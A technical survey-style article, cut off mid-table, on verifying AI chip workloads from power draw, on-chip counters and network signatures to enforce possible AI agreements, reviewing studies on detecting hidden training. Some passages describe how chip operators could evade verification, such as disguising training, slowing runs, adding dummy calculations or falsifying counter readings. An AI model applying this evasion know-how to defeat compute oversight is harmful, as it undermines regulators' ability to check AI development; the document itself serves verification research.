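# Verifying how AI chips are used from signatures in power draw and other high-level measurements

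## Checking what AI chips do without seeing their code or data

Signatures of high-level chip measures are patterns in the power draw, memory use, timing and network traffic of AI chips that indicate what kind of work the chips are doing. An outside inspector who can read these patterns may be able to check an operator's account of its own computers without seeing its code, AI models or data. Scher and Thiergart (2024) named the method in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey of ways for states to check each other's compliance with possible future AI agreements. They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. The first direct experiments of the method came in 2026.

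### Chips, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple arithmetic operations in parallel. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), such as NVIDIA's H100 and H200, but Google designs its own kind, the TPU. AI chips differ from the GPU in a gaming computer partly because they have fast links to one another, which let hundreds or thousands of them work on one model for weeks or months. Developers produce large models this way, and these models concern Shavit (2023) in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a language model.

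A model consists largely of numbers called weights, often billions of them. Training is the computation that changes the weights. In each training step, the model makes predictions from a batch of data (the forward pass), the chip works out how each weight contributed to the errors (the backward pass), and the weights are then changed (the optimizer update). Inference means running the finished model to produce outputs, without changing the weights. In a language model, the chip first reads the prompt (prefill), then generates the answer one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time (decode). Arithmetic speed limits prefill, while memory speed limits decode. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that inference has no backward pass or optimizer update. An outside observer can look for this difference.

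An agreement might well restrict training and leave inference alone. One reason to focus on training is that the computation it uses can be counted, and the amount roughly indicates how capable, and perhaps how dangerous, the resulting model will be. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Shavit adds that once a model exists, people can copy its weights undetectably and run it on consumer hardware, so rules about chips are most effective while the model is still being trained. The reason to leave inference alone is that shutting the chips down would stop not only training but also, as Scher and Thiergart note, any valuable or critical services the same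 chips provide.

Training computation may not remain a good proxy for danger. Scher and Thiergart expect better algorithms to fit dangerous training runs into less computation. They also expect substantial danger from post-training (further training after the main run) and from inference on existing models. A method that can only tell training from inference has the same weakness.

### The operator and the verifier

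The operator runs the chips and controls their software. The verifier is an outside party that checks whether the operator follows the agreed rules. For example, a regulator might check a company, or one government might check another. The operator usually begins with a declaration of which workloads (computing jobs) run on its chips.

The operator worries about theft. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. Code and training data contain trade secrets, and inference traffic contains customers' private requests. Scher and Thiergart consider a world where governments run the leading AI projects, and compare the sensitivity of this information there to that of the location of nuclear weapons. An operator in that position would not let a rival's inspectors browse its servers, even if it were complying with every rule.

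The verifier worries that the operator's declaration may be false. Shavit treats the operator as a "covert adversary", one that may gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an inspector standing next to a running machine without special tools could learn almost nothing about what it is computing. Scher and Thiergart consider states that might spend billions of dollars on evasion, so they set a high bar for verification. For example, it should make a prohibited training run take more than a hundred times as long. They accept that weaker measures can be useful in combination.

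Signatures can help only in a data centre that the verifier knows about and can measure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, separates checking declared uses from searching for undeclared ones, and divides that search between known data centres and hidden ones.

### Ways to check a workload, from most disclosure to least

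Four broad methods are available, and they differ in how much the operator has to reveal. The less a method reveals, the harder the verifier generally has to work to draw a conclusion.

| Method | What the verifier needs | What the operator exposes | Readiness as Scher and Thiergart judged it in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | Inspectors with access to the software | Code, often including the model's design | No significant new research needed |
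| Re-execution | Full records of the work and a computing cluster that both sides trust | Weights, data and settings, inside that cluster | Medium feasibility, 1–5 years |
| Attestation by the chip | Secure hardware that both sides trust | Signed or scrambled records, if the security holds | Medium feasibility, 2–5 years for new secure hardware |
| High-level measures | Sensors or chip readings; for signatures, also temporary code access | Patterns of power, timing and traffic | High feasibility, under 2 years for signatures |

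The simplest way to check what AI chips are doing is to have inspectors read the code. Scher and Thiergart use this option to show that access can substitute for technology, because a government willing to admit inspectors does not have to wait for new hardware. The inspectors still need some assurance that the code they are shown is what the chips are running.

Re-execution means running a sample of the declared work again on trusted hardware to check whether the results match. In Shavit's version, the operator keeps a training transcript, which holds the data in order, the settings, and copies of the weights saved at intervals. The verifier picks a few intervals. For each one, the trusted cluster starts from the saved weights W_i, repeats the next k training steps with the recorded data, and compares its result, W′_(i+k), with the weights the operator saved at that point. The interval passes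 if the distance ‖W_(i+k) − W′_(i+k)‖ is below a small tolerance ε, which is needed because hardware noise makes even two honest repetitions differ. The cluster has no outside connection and needs to report only whether the check succeeded, so in principle the verifier never sees the weights. In practice, both sides must trust the same machines, and Shavit reports that researchers had already forged transcripts that fooled an earlier version of the test.

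In attestation, the chip, or a secure processor next to it, issues a cryptographically signed record of the program it ran. Limited forms exist. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips offer confidential computing, which protects data during processing and supports credible claims about it. A more ambitious design, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), puts the AI chip and a secure processor together in a tamper-proof enclosure. However, the operator has the chip in its own building, and if it extracts the chip's secret key, it can sign any record it likes. Baker and colleagues say on-chip features provide the most transparency of their six layers of verification, but they also list severe security problems, including untrusted suppliers and existing chips that may need replacing.

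High-level measures are readings such as power, utilisation, memory use and network volume, none of which contains code, weights or data. They can come from on-chip counters, which the chip reports through software such as NVIDIA's NVML, or from an external probe, which is a separate sensor owned by the verifier. Gargiulo and Kulp observe that the operator's own software reads the counters, so a dishonest operator could invent the numbers or replay old ones from an authorised job. Better analysis can't solve this problem. An external probe avoids it but requires physical access to the site and probably continuous supervision. With either source, the verifier has to infer the work from its side effects, which the operator can try to change.

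### From weight snapshots to signatures

Shavit's 2023 proposal combined logging on the chip with re-execution. The chip's firmware (its built-in low-level software) would interrupt the chip at random moments and record a hash, a short fingerprint, of the weights in memory. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, and the operator would have to produce a matching transcript for every hash they found.

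Inspecting a relatively small random sample of chips can catch a large run. Suppose the rule-breaking part of a run takes about 10^25 operations and keeps 314 of an operator's 100,000 H100s busy for a year. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip in the run has a probability of 1 − e^(−3), about 95%, of recording at least one in a given 30 days. A randomly chosen chip then holds evidence of the run with probability q ≈ 0.00314 × 0.95 ≈ 0.003, and s inspections all miss with probability (1 − q)^s. Reducing that probability to 10% takes 771 inspections a year. For a run the size of GPT-3's, at about 3 × 10^23 operations, it takes 24,300. Shavit also estimated that catching a 10^25 run anywhere among ten million chips worldwide would take around 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021.

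But Shavit acknowledges a gap in the scheme. AI chips also do climate modelling and other scientific work, and there was no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a neural network, and so ought to log its weights, or doing exempt work. Until someone found one, some chips would have to stay outside the system, and the verifier could be assured only about the chips that the operator agreed to submit. Shavit also called for less exact checks that need fewer resources and could trigger the more demanding ones. Power readings are an obvious candidate both for identifying training and for these rougher checks.

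In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a catalogue of unanswered technical questions in AI policy first released in July 2024, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) list as an open problem whether anyone can reliably classify a workload as training, inference or non-AI work, for example from signatures in processor utilisation. Cloud companies already collect a lot of high-level data about their customers' jobs. It is not yet known whether a classifier built on such data would keep working as hardware, software and algorithms change, or if customers add noise or split a job across several accounts and providers. Reuel and colleagues also discuss two ways to verify workloads more exactly, attestation and Shavit's trusted cluster, but neither is ready at the largest scale. They warn that some ways of verifying workloads could enable far-reaching control over AI chips, and suggest limiting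 the regulator's powers by design.

Scher and Thiergart were sceptical of classifying workloads only from outside. They suggested that an operator might run its training 20% slower to make it resemble inference, and that a state could easily tolerate the slowdown. They proposed giving inspectors temporary rather than permanent access to the code. Inspectors would watch the operator run approved work, record the high-level measurements, and later check that the chips still produced similar readings. Major changes to the work would require another inspection. They did not know how stable the signatures would be over time. A year later, Baker and colleagues included analog sensors in one of their six layers of verification, and listed designing suitable sensors and predicting a workload's physical signature among the unsolved problems.

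### Four different things a verifier might want to know

A single power trace may help answer four questions about a chip: whether it is doing AI work at all, whether it is training, whether it is doing what the operator declared, and how much computation it did. A good answer to one question can leave the others unanswered, and not all proposed rules depend on the same one.

Telling whether a chip does AI work at all matters most for exemptions. *Article VII*, the chip-use article of a draft AI treaty, allows for different arrangements at intelligence agencies or militaries with large data centres unrelated to AI, but inspectors would still have to verify that no dangerous AI work happens there. In April 2026 Ansari judged that power monitoring alone could not separate AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling, and found no published study of its false-alarm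 rate. By September there was some evidence from one chip. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of an H200, recorded 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, and separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. That figure applies to operators who are not trying to hide what their chips are doing.

Enforcing a cap on large training runs requires evidence about training specifically. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would set limits in FLOP and verify them by tracking chips and checking their use. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) summarises the proposal as requiring every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to register and accept monitoring. Researchers have measured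 training on real GPUs, but *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) used simulated power data for whole data centres because real recordings were not available. Detecting training also does not show that anyone has broken a rule. Shavit notes that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.

If the agreement permits some training, the verifier may care less about the category of work than about whether the work matches what was declared. The verifier then doesn't have to anticipate every form of forbidden work, because any departure from the declared work is a reason to investigate. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, found no earlier empirical study that had tried this with signals measured outside the chip, and tested it on one H200 running a small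 language model. The method caught almost all of the hidden training, provided the recordings of declared work were complete and genuine.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing power, for example among AI research and development, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. The proposal depends heavily on companies making true declarations. Lifland argues that nearly every plan to slow AI development, short of switching off the GPUs, needs such a system, because the natural way to cheat is to do the forbidden work on compute that nobody effectively monitors. Signatures could plausibly help auditors tell serving customers from training, but they are much less likely to help tell safety research from other research, since both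 can involve training the same kinds of model on the same chips.

Identifying a workload as training does not show whether it used 10^24 operations or 10^26, which a verifier needs to know to check a FLOP limit. Declared totals can also mislead. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, because training software often repeats calculations to save memory. An operator could try to hide other work in a gap of that size. This complicates compute accounting, which tries to show that too little unverified chip time remains for a violation. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes the size and speed of training and inference compute among the claims that a verification system might cover.

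The proposal in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) also requires measuring quantities, in this case GPU-hours. Companies would log every workload and shift compute away from research that makes AI more capable. In the paper's example, that research's share of compute falls from 66% to 20%. Dean and Larsen consider their baseline logging method too weak to verify a slowdown under adversarial pressure, but argue that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

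So far these are proposals. Ansari found that compute governance in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom relied on figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical check, and that international schemes had not got beyond concepts or early negotiation. Political interest has grown since. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. (Amodo has a commercial interest, having hosted the H200 used by Kimpson and by Gargiulo and Kulp.) The May 2026 summit in Beijing led to new government talks on AI between the United States and China. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced the talks as a formal outcome but Washington issued no parallel statement,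 and it lists access and verification among the likely points of friction. In November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examined in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* how the two countries could turn AI commitments into concrete, checkable claims. They found that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and called for more research and testing before the two sides agree on practical arrangements.

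## How a chip's work shows in its power draw and other measurements

A bit inside a chip is a voltage on a tiny piece of circuit, and raising that voltage takes energy. A chip that flips many bits per second therefore draws more power than one that flips few. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from the standard power law for digital chips:

P = αCV²f + P_static

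P is the chip's power draw in watts, V is the supply voltage, and f is the clock frequency in cycles per second. C is the total capacitance of the chip's logic, or the charge it stores per volt. The activity factor α is the fraction of C that switches in a cycle. P_static is the power the chip draws even when nothing switches.

The workload changes α most directly. A chip multiplying large matrices switches much of its arithmetic circuitry in every cycle, while a chip waiting for data switches little of it. The values of the numbers also affect α, because they determine how many bits flip. The chip's design fixes C. The voltage V and clock frequency f usually move together, since a faster clock needs a higher voltage, and lowering both by 10% cuts the first term by about 27% (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). The chip adjusts voltage and frequency to stay within its power limit, and the operator can also set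 the clock frequency manually.

*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports a draw of 72.5 W for an idle H100 and 696 W for one under a stress test. This leaves a wide range for signatures to appear in. But a verifier who measures only power from outside the chip can't tell a busy chip with a slow clock from a less busy chip with a fast one, because both can draw the same amount. Changes in power over time are more informative than any single reading, and they come from the order in which a workload does arithmetic and moves data.

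### Waiting for arithmetic or waiting for memory

An H200 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers but can fetch only 4.8 trillion bytes per second from its memory, a ratio of about 206 operations per byte. A task that does fewer operations per byte than this leaves the arithmetic units waiting for data (memory-bound), and a task that does more keeps them busy (compute-bound). *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (Ma, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) uses this threshold to explain the two phases of inference.

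A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, and the chip does one multiplication and one addition with it for each token. If the chip processes N tokens at once, it does about N operations per byte of weights, ignoring other memory traffic. Prefill of a 4,096-token prompt is therefore far above the threshold, while decode for a single user, which handles one token at a time, is far below it at about one operation per byte.

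Compute-bound work usually draws more power than memory-bound work. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for an inference chip, reports that an H100 used 90% of its rated power in prefill and 34% in decode when it served few requests at once. Ma and colleagues measured 147–292 W for most decode on an H200 rated at 700 W. The power was low partly because the H200 sat idle between small tasks while the host computer launched the next one.

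However, memory-bound work can also draw a lot of power. When Ma and colleagues generated many long answers at once, the chip's power draw came close to its 700 W rating with some models, even during decode. According to *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026), a memory-bound benchmark needs about 350 W on an H100 but at least 550 W on an H200, whose faster memory uses more power. On small GPUs in laptops and embedded devices, *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) found essentially the same average power in prefill and decode. A verifier who flagged every chip above, say, 400 W would therefore make many mistakes.

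### One training step

The forward and backward passes both process many tokens at once, so their speed depends mostly on how fast the chip does arithmetic. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,788 runs of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) at ten readings per second. The forward pass appears as a short stretch of high power. The backward pass lasts longer and its power varies more, because a typical layer needs one matrix multiplication going forward and two going backward. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) treat this extra arithmetic as a physical constraint on hiding training, since it uses energy however the operator writes the software.

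Memory speed limits the optimizer update. *FORGE* (2026), a paper on saving memory during training, explains that this phase moves far more bytes than it performs arithmetic operations. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight. With 32-bit numbers, it reads four values per weight (the weight, its gradient and the two averages) and writes three back, moving 28 bytes for roughly a dozen operations, or less than one operation per byte. The arithmetic units are mostly idle, so α falls and the trace dips briefly before the next forward pass begins.

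Gargiulo and Kulp measured this dip with their probe on an H200's power cables. They calculated the strength of the current signal in frames of 0.5 milliseconds, averaged it over 20 milliseconds, and defined the depth of the dip as

depth = 1 − (lowest averaged strength) / (median strength).

The signal is fairly flat during forward and backward passes, so the depth of the dip is close to 0 without an update. In recordings where a brief update interrupted a long stretch of inference, the median depth was about 0.68. An idle chip also has a weak signal, but it is mostly high-frequency noise and a tone at 500 kHz, while most of the update's signal is below 10 kHz. The dip is shorter in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that changes only a small fraction of the parameters.

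The probe detects only changes in current at 34 Hz or faster, so it misses the current's steady level. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore measured a drop in the current's fluctuations, not in average power. Average power may well fall by less, given how much power the H200's memory can use.

In gradient accumulation, the chip runs several forward and backward passes before each update, so the dips in power are further apart. Operators also periodically save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state. Wang and colleagues saw power drop during these saves almost to the level of an active but unoccupied GPU.

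High memory use can also suggest that a chip is training a model, because training requires memory for weights, gradients, the optimizer's running averages and intermediate results. *FORGE* measured a peak of 60 GB when training a model with eight billion parameters, whose 16-bit weights alone take up 16 GB. However, inference software often reserves most of the memory in advance, which weakens this evidence.

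### One inference request

An inference request begins with prefill, which briefly draws high power, and continues with decode, which lasts longer and usually draws less. Wang and colleagues saw power swing repeatedly between prefill and decode levels under continuous serving, but it did not fall to the idle level the way it does when training stops for a checkpoint.

Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings contain only prefill-style forward passes, with no decode. In one respect, this makes inference harder to distinguish from training, because prefill resembles training's forward pass more closely than decode does. But decode takes up most of the time in ordinary language-model serving, and the recordings don't show how it appears in a fast probe's measurements.

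### From one chip to a whole data centre

Large training runs split each batch of data among thousands of chips. Each chip calculates gradients, the numbers that indicate how the weights should change, from its share. The chips then exchange and average their gradients so that every copy of the model receives the same update, and none can begin the next step until the exchange is complete. During the exchange, network traffic rises while the arithmetic units are partly idle.

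*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports power readings from a large production job. GPUs ran close to their rated power while computing and could fall close to idle power while communicating. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins et al., 2026) reports that an H100's power draw can drop by about 80% within milliseconds. It estimates that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating.

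The swings are so large because the chips' power draws rise and fall together. The combined swing of N chips in step is N times that of one chip, whereas independent fluctuations grow only with √N. For 10,000 chips, that means a combined swing 10,000 times that of one chip if they are in step, but only about 100 times if they are independent. Inference servers are closer to the independent case, since requests reach them at different times. Patel, Choukse and colleagues had already reported this difference in *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (2024), where training power could change by 37.5% of the provisioned capacity within two seconds, and inference power by at most 9%.

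As a rule of thumb, a synchronised job repeats its cycle about once a second, but the period varies. In the production job that Choukse and colleagues analysed, most fluctuations were between 0.2 and 3 Hz, or one cycle every five seconds to three per second. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that the Virginia utility Dominion recorded a data-centre cycle of about 0.40 Hz and at first mistook it for a grid stability problem. Jensen and colleagues show a trace whose largest dips are 22 seconds apart. Computing typically takes up 55–80% of each cycle, according to *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025).

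Smaller experiments show that the pattern depends on the job. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) found that a server with eight H100s peaked at about 8.4 kW in training, 18% below its 10.2 kW rating. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) used that data for modelling and found that deep networks produced regular blocks of high power separated by troughs, while shallow image classifiers drew nearly constant power. Vercellino and colleagues trained an image generator on 64 H100s and saw power range from about 12 to 48 kW, mainly because of evaluation phases, when the model was generating test images, rather than training steps.

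Operators want to remove these swings because they can damage equipment. *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026) reports turbines that cracked and batteries that needed replacing within months or even weeks. One remedy is to run dummy calculations whenever power would otherwise drop. Meta did this in a 150 MW data centre with 83,000 GPUs. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) reports that it removed the training pulses completely and slowed the work by less than 3%. Another is to put a battery in each rack. The prototype built by Jensen and colleagues turned a sudden 80% drop into a gradual change over tens of seconds.

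An honest operator may therefore weaken its training signature just to protect the grid. If the operator uses a battery to smooth its power draw, a verifier can still see the swings by measuring between the battery and the chips. Dummy calculations are harder to get around because they change the power draw of the chip itself.

### Where to measure

The four main measuring points differ in how much detail they offer and in who can tamper with the result.

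| Measuring point | Sampling rate | What is visible | What is lost | Who controls the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip counters | About 10 new power values per second on NVIDIA GPUs; monitoring software often reads one per second | Power, temperature, clocks, utilisation, memory use, traffic to the host computer | Changes shorter than the averaging window | The operator, unless tamper-resistant hardware protects the readings |
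| Probe on the chip's supply cable | 10 million readings per second in Gargiulo and Kulp's set-up | Phases within a training step | Memory use and other non-power readings; with their probe, also average power | The verifier, if it has secure access to the chip |
| Rack or facility meter | One logged value every few seconds at Meta; 20 per second in one simulation | Combined power of many chips, including the shared rhythm of training | Individual chips, very fast changes, swings that a battery absorbs | The verifier, if it owns the meter; the operator controls the equipment between meter and chips |
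| Network equipment | Depends on the equipment | Volume and timing of traffic between chips | Work that stays inside a chip | The operator for its own switches; the verifier for a device it installs and secures |

On-chip counters offer the widest range of readings. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of them once per second: power, temperature, GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory used, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction between the GPU and its host. Collecting them does not measurably slow the chip. A dishonest operator could falsify the readings, so Rahman and Tajdari assume that future hardware will prevent tampering.

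The counters also blur fast changes. *PowerSensor3* (2025) notes that NVIDIA's built-in sensor updates only about ten times a second. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) found errors of roughly ±5%, and that an H100 averages power over either 25 milliseconds or one second, depending on which reading the software requests. Averaging over a window of τ seconds multiplies a regular swing at frequency f by |sin(πfτ)/(πfτ)|. With a one-second window, a 0.4 Hz swing keeps about 76% of its size, while a 1 Hz swing disappears. The 25-millisecond reading preserves both almost perfectly.

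A probe on the supply cable is much faster, but most of that speed may be unnecessary. Gargiulo and Kulp found almost all of the signal's energy below 20 kHz, and the phases of training differed most clearly below 200 Hz. Getting access to the chips is the harder problem. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* argues that inspectors will rarely get so close to individual chips, and that a meter on a rack or at the facility's power input is more realistic.

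At the facility level, power supplies have already smoothed the signal. A GPU can change its power within microseconds, but *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* puts the limit for facility-level changes at roughly 50 milliseconds. A one-second cycle is still easily visible if the meter is fast enough. Meta's rack power supplies take a reading every 100 milliseconds, but they average over a second and log a value only every few seconds. The detector in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* needs at least two samples per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Meta's ordinary logs would not meet that requirement, so a verifier would probably need its own meter or access to faster data.

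Kimpson and colleagues tested only power, but they also mention antennas, microphones and thermal cameras, which they left to future work. Changing currents produce electromagnetic fields, which an antenna can pick up without touching the cable, though the fields of neighbouring chips overlap. Microphones can pick up sound from fans and vibrating components. Temperature changes much more slowly, because metal and coolant take time to warm up, so a thermal camera would show whether a rack was busy but probably not the individual training steps.

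### A training step and a stretch of decode in one trace

Suppose a meter records the power draw of one GPU in a large training job ten times per second for 300 seconds. Each training step lasts one second. The GPU draws 700 W for the first 0.7 seconds, spending about 0.23 seconds on the forward pass and 0.47 on the backward pass, which needs twice the arithmetic. The GPUs then exchange gradients and update the weights, and power falls by 80% to 140 W for the remaining 0.3 seconds. The trace consists of 300 identical blocks, averaging 532 W.

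The GPU then switches to decode for another 300 seconds. Its average power falls to 215 W, which Ma and colleagues measured for one model. As requests come and go, the readings vary randomly around this average with a standard deviation of 50 W. The averages alone would distinguish the two workloads in this example, but a large batch of long answers could bring decode's average power much closer to training's.

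A frequency spectrum doesn't depend on the average. It describes the trace as a sum of regular waves and gives the strength of each one. For repeated blocks with a power drop ΔP and a busy fraction ρ, the wave at the step frequency has amplitude

A = (2ΔP/π) × sin(πρ) = (2 × 560 W/π) × sin(0.7π) ≈ 290 W.

The training spectrum therefore has a tall, narrow peak at 1 Hz, with smaller peaks at multiples of 1 Hz because the blocks have sharp edges. The random scatter of decode spreads over the 1,500 frequencies that 3,000 readings can distinguish, so each has a typical amplitude of 2 × 50 W/√3000, or about 2 W. A longer recording would lower this background without lowering the training peak.

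Wang and colleagues use a single number, the spectral entropy, to measure how concentrated a spectrum is:

H = −Σ p_k log p_k / log K

Here p_k is the share of the fluctuations' energy at the k-th of K frequencies. H is 0 if all the energy is at one frequency and 1 if it is spread evenly. In this example, H is about 0.14 for training and about 0.94 for decode.

Real training steps vary in length, which makes the peak lower and wider. In the simulation in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, random variation of 10% spreads a 1 Hz peak over about 0.06 Hz, or about 19 neighbouring frequencies in a 300-second recording. The peak also drifts as hardware slows down or heats up. The simulated decode has no peak because the mix of requests is assumed to change with every token. But Wang and colleagues measured power rising and falling at regular intervals when they kept a fixed number of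 equally long requests running, because the requests finished together and new ones started together. Ordinary traffic, with requests of different lengths arriving at random times, should blur this pattern.

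## Classifiers trained on labelled examples of training and inference

A verifier can train a classifier to tell permitted work from prohibited work. The verifier records chips doing known work, labels each recording as training, inference or non-AI, and fits the classifier to the recordings. The classifier can then label readings from a chip whose work the verifier doesn't know. In 2026, two studies tested this approach against operators who disguise their training. Rahman and Tajdari used on-chip counters, while Gargiulo and Kulp used an external probe. Both classifiers recognised ordinary training almost every time, but they often missed training that was disguised in one particular way. A later test suggests that a classifier fitted to one set of workloads can fail badly on another.

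### From recordings to an alarm

The verifier starts by collecting labelled recordings on machines it owns or rents, where it knows what is running. The recordings need to cover a wide variety of models, chips and settings, because the classifier learns only from them.

It then cuts the recordings into windows of equal length, because jobs last from seconds to months and a verifier can't wait for a job to finish before judging it. With 30-second windows that start every 15 seconds, a five-minute recording yields 19 windows.

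Next, the verifier turns each window into a list of numbers, called features. Some are simple, such as the average power or the highest memory use. Others describe how the readings change over time. The autocorrelation, for example, compares each reading x_t with the one k readings later, where x̄ is the window's average:

r_k = Σ (x_t − x̄)(x_(t+k) − x̄) / Σ (x_t − x̄)²

The autocorrelation at lag k is high if the readings repeat every k steps and near zero if they vary at random. Features like this are necessary because training and inference often produce similar readings at any one moment. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training configurations on an H100, and in 101 of them the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range for training.

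Both studies then fit a random forest. This is a collection of decision trees, each of which sorts windows by a series of yes-or-no tests (is the power varying by more than 20%?) until it arrives at a label. A single tree tends to pick up accidents of its examples. A forest reduces this problem by fitting each tree to a different random sample of the windows and offering it random subsets of the features. The score of a new window is the share of trees that vote for training:

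s = (trees voting for training) / (all trees)

The verifier flags the window if s is above a threshold τ. If 260 of 400 trees vote for training, s is 0.65, so the verifier would flag the window at τ = 0.5 but not at τ = 0.7. A lower threshold catches more training but also flags more innocent work. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator searching for secret training would want a low threshold, while a cloud provider that doesn't want to bother its customers would prefer a high one.

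Researchers have to test the classifier on work it hasn't seen. They usually divide the recordings into five parts, fit the classifier to four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. Two overlapping windows from the same run are nearly identical, so fitting on one and testing on the other shows little about how the classifier handles new work. Rahman and Tajdari therefore keep all windows of a run in the same part, and Gargiulo and Kulp do the same with all recordings of a language model. Leaving an entire type of chip or disguise out of the fitting data and testing on it is harder.

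### Earlier work on supercomputers

People who run supercomputers had already tried this method on scientific programs. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) wanted to detect misuse, such as when researchers mined cryptocurrency on a machine owned by the US National Science Foundation. They measured the current flowing into a rack of 36 servers 120 times a second and trained a random forest on two-second windows of the data. At its best, the method identified programs with 97% precision (the share of its identifications that were correct) and 95% recall (the share of a program's samples that it found). The forest recognised three benchmarks perfectly but found only 3% of the samples of another, whose current closely resembles that of a different benchmark.

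*Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures* (Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues, 2021) repeated the idea on an IBM server, with meters between the server and the wall socket. The classifier gave each new sample the label of the most similar known one. Its F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), was 98% on one set of benchmarks. The score fell to 85% on a second set, in which the degree of parallelism also varied, so even an innocent change of settings can make a known program harder to recognise.

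Karimi, Sattar and colleagues (2024), in *Profiling and Modeling of Power Characteristics of Leadership-Scale HPC System Workloads*, used a much larger dataset of more than 60,000 jobs from the Summit supercomputer. They had no labels, so they computed 186 features per job, grouped jobs with similar power profiles, and trained a classifier on the groups. The classifier can also mark a job as "unknown", whereas an ordinary classifier assigns every job to a class it knows, even a job unlike any of its examples. Being unable to flag unfamiliar jobs would be a serious weakness in AI verification, because AI developers keep changing their software and models.

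No one in these experiments was trying to hide anything. Copos and Peisert explicitly excluded users who try to avoid detection. Köhler and colleagues wanted to place jobs on suitable hardware, and Karimi and colleagues wanted to save energy. Neither aim gives anyone a reason to disguise a job.

### Nine counters and twenty disguises

Rahman and Tajdari designed their study around operators who do have such a reason. They made 1,404 runs, totalling about 117 GPU-hours, and read the nine counters once per second. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. Almost half of the training runs (421) were disguised. The nine GPU models came from four NVIDIA generations and ranged from a laptop GPU to the B200, a data-centre chip.

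Each window lasts 5, 15, 30 or 60 seconds and yields 166 features. Most are ordinary statistics, 13 for each of the nine counters. The rest include autocorrelations, the rate at which memory use grows, and the time it takes to level off. With one reading per second, the classifier can't follow a training step that lasts a second or less, so it has to rely on slower patterns.

The forest has 400 trees and works in two stages. The first stage uses all the features to separate AI work from other work. The second separates training from inference, and Rahman and Tajdari removed the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed from its features. Otherwise the classifier might memorise the levels of particular GPUs and models, and an operator could fool it by copying the levels of typical inference.

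With 30-second windows, the classifier identified whether a chip was training with 98.2% accuracy. It caught 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other windows. Accuracy barely changed with shorter windows and was still 98.15% at five seconds. But a 3.1% false-alarm rate is high for continuous monitoring. A verifier that scored a new window every 15 seconds would flag a chip that never trains about 176 times a day, so it would have to combine many windows before acting.

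The 98.2% also includes disguised runs, but the classifier had already seen other examples of most of those disguises. To find out how it would handle new ones, Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds in which they invented disguises that exploited the current classifier's weaknesses, then retrained it with the new examples and sometimes added features. This produced twenty families of disguise. They tested each family on a classifier trained on the other nineteen.

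| Round | Type of disguise | Detection by a classifier that knew no disguises | Detection by a classifier that knew only other disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
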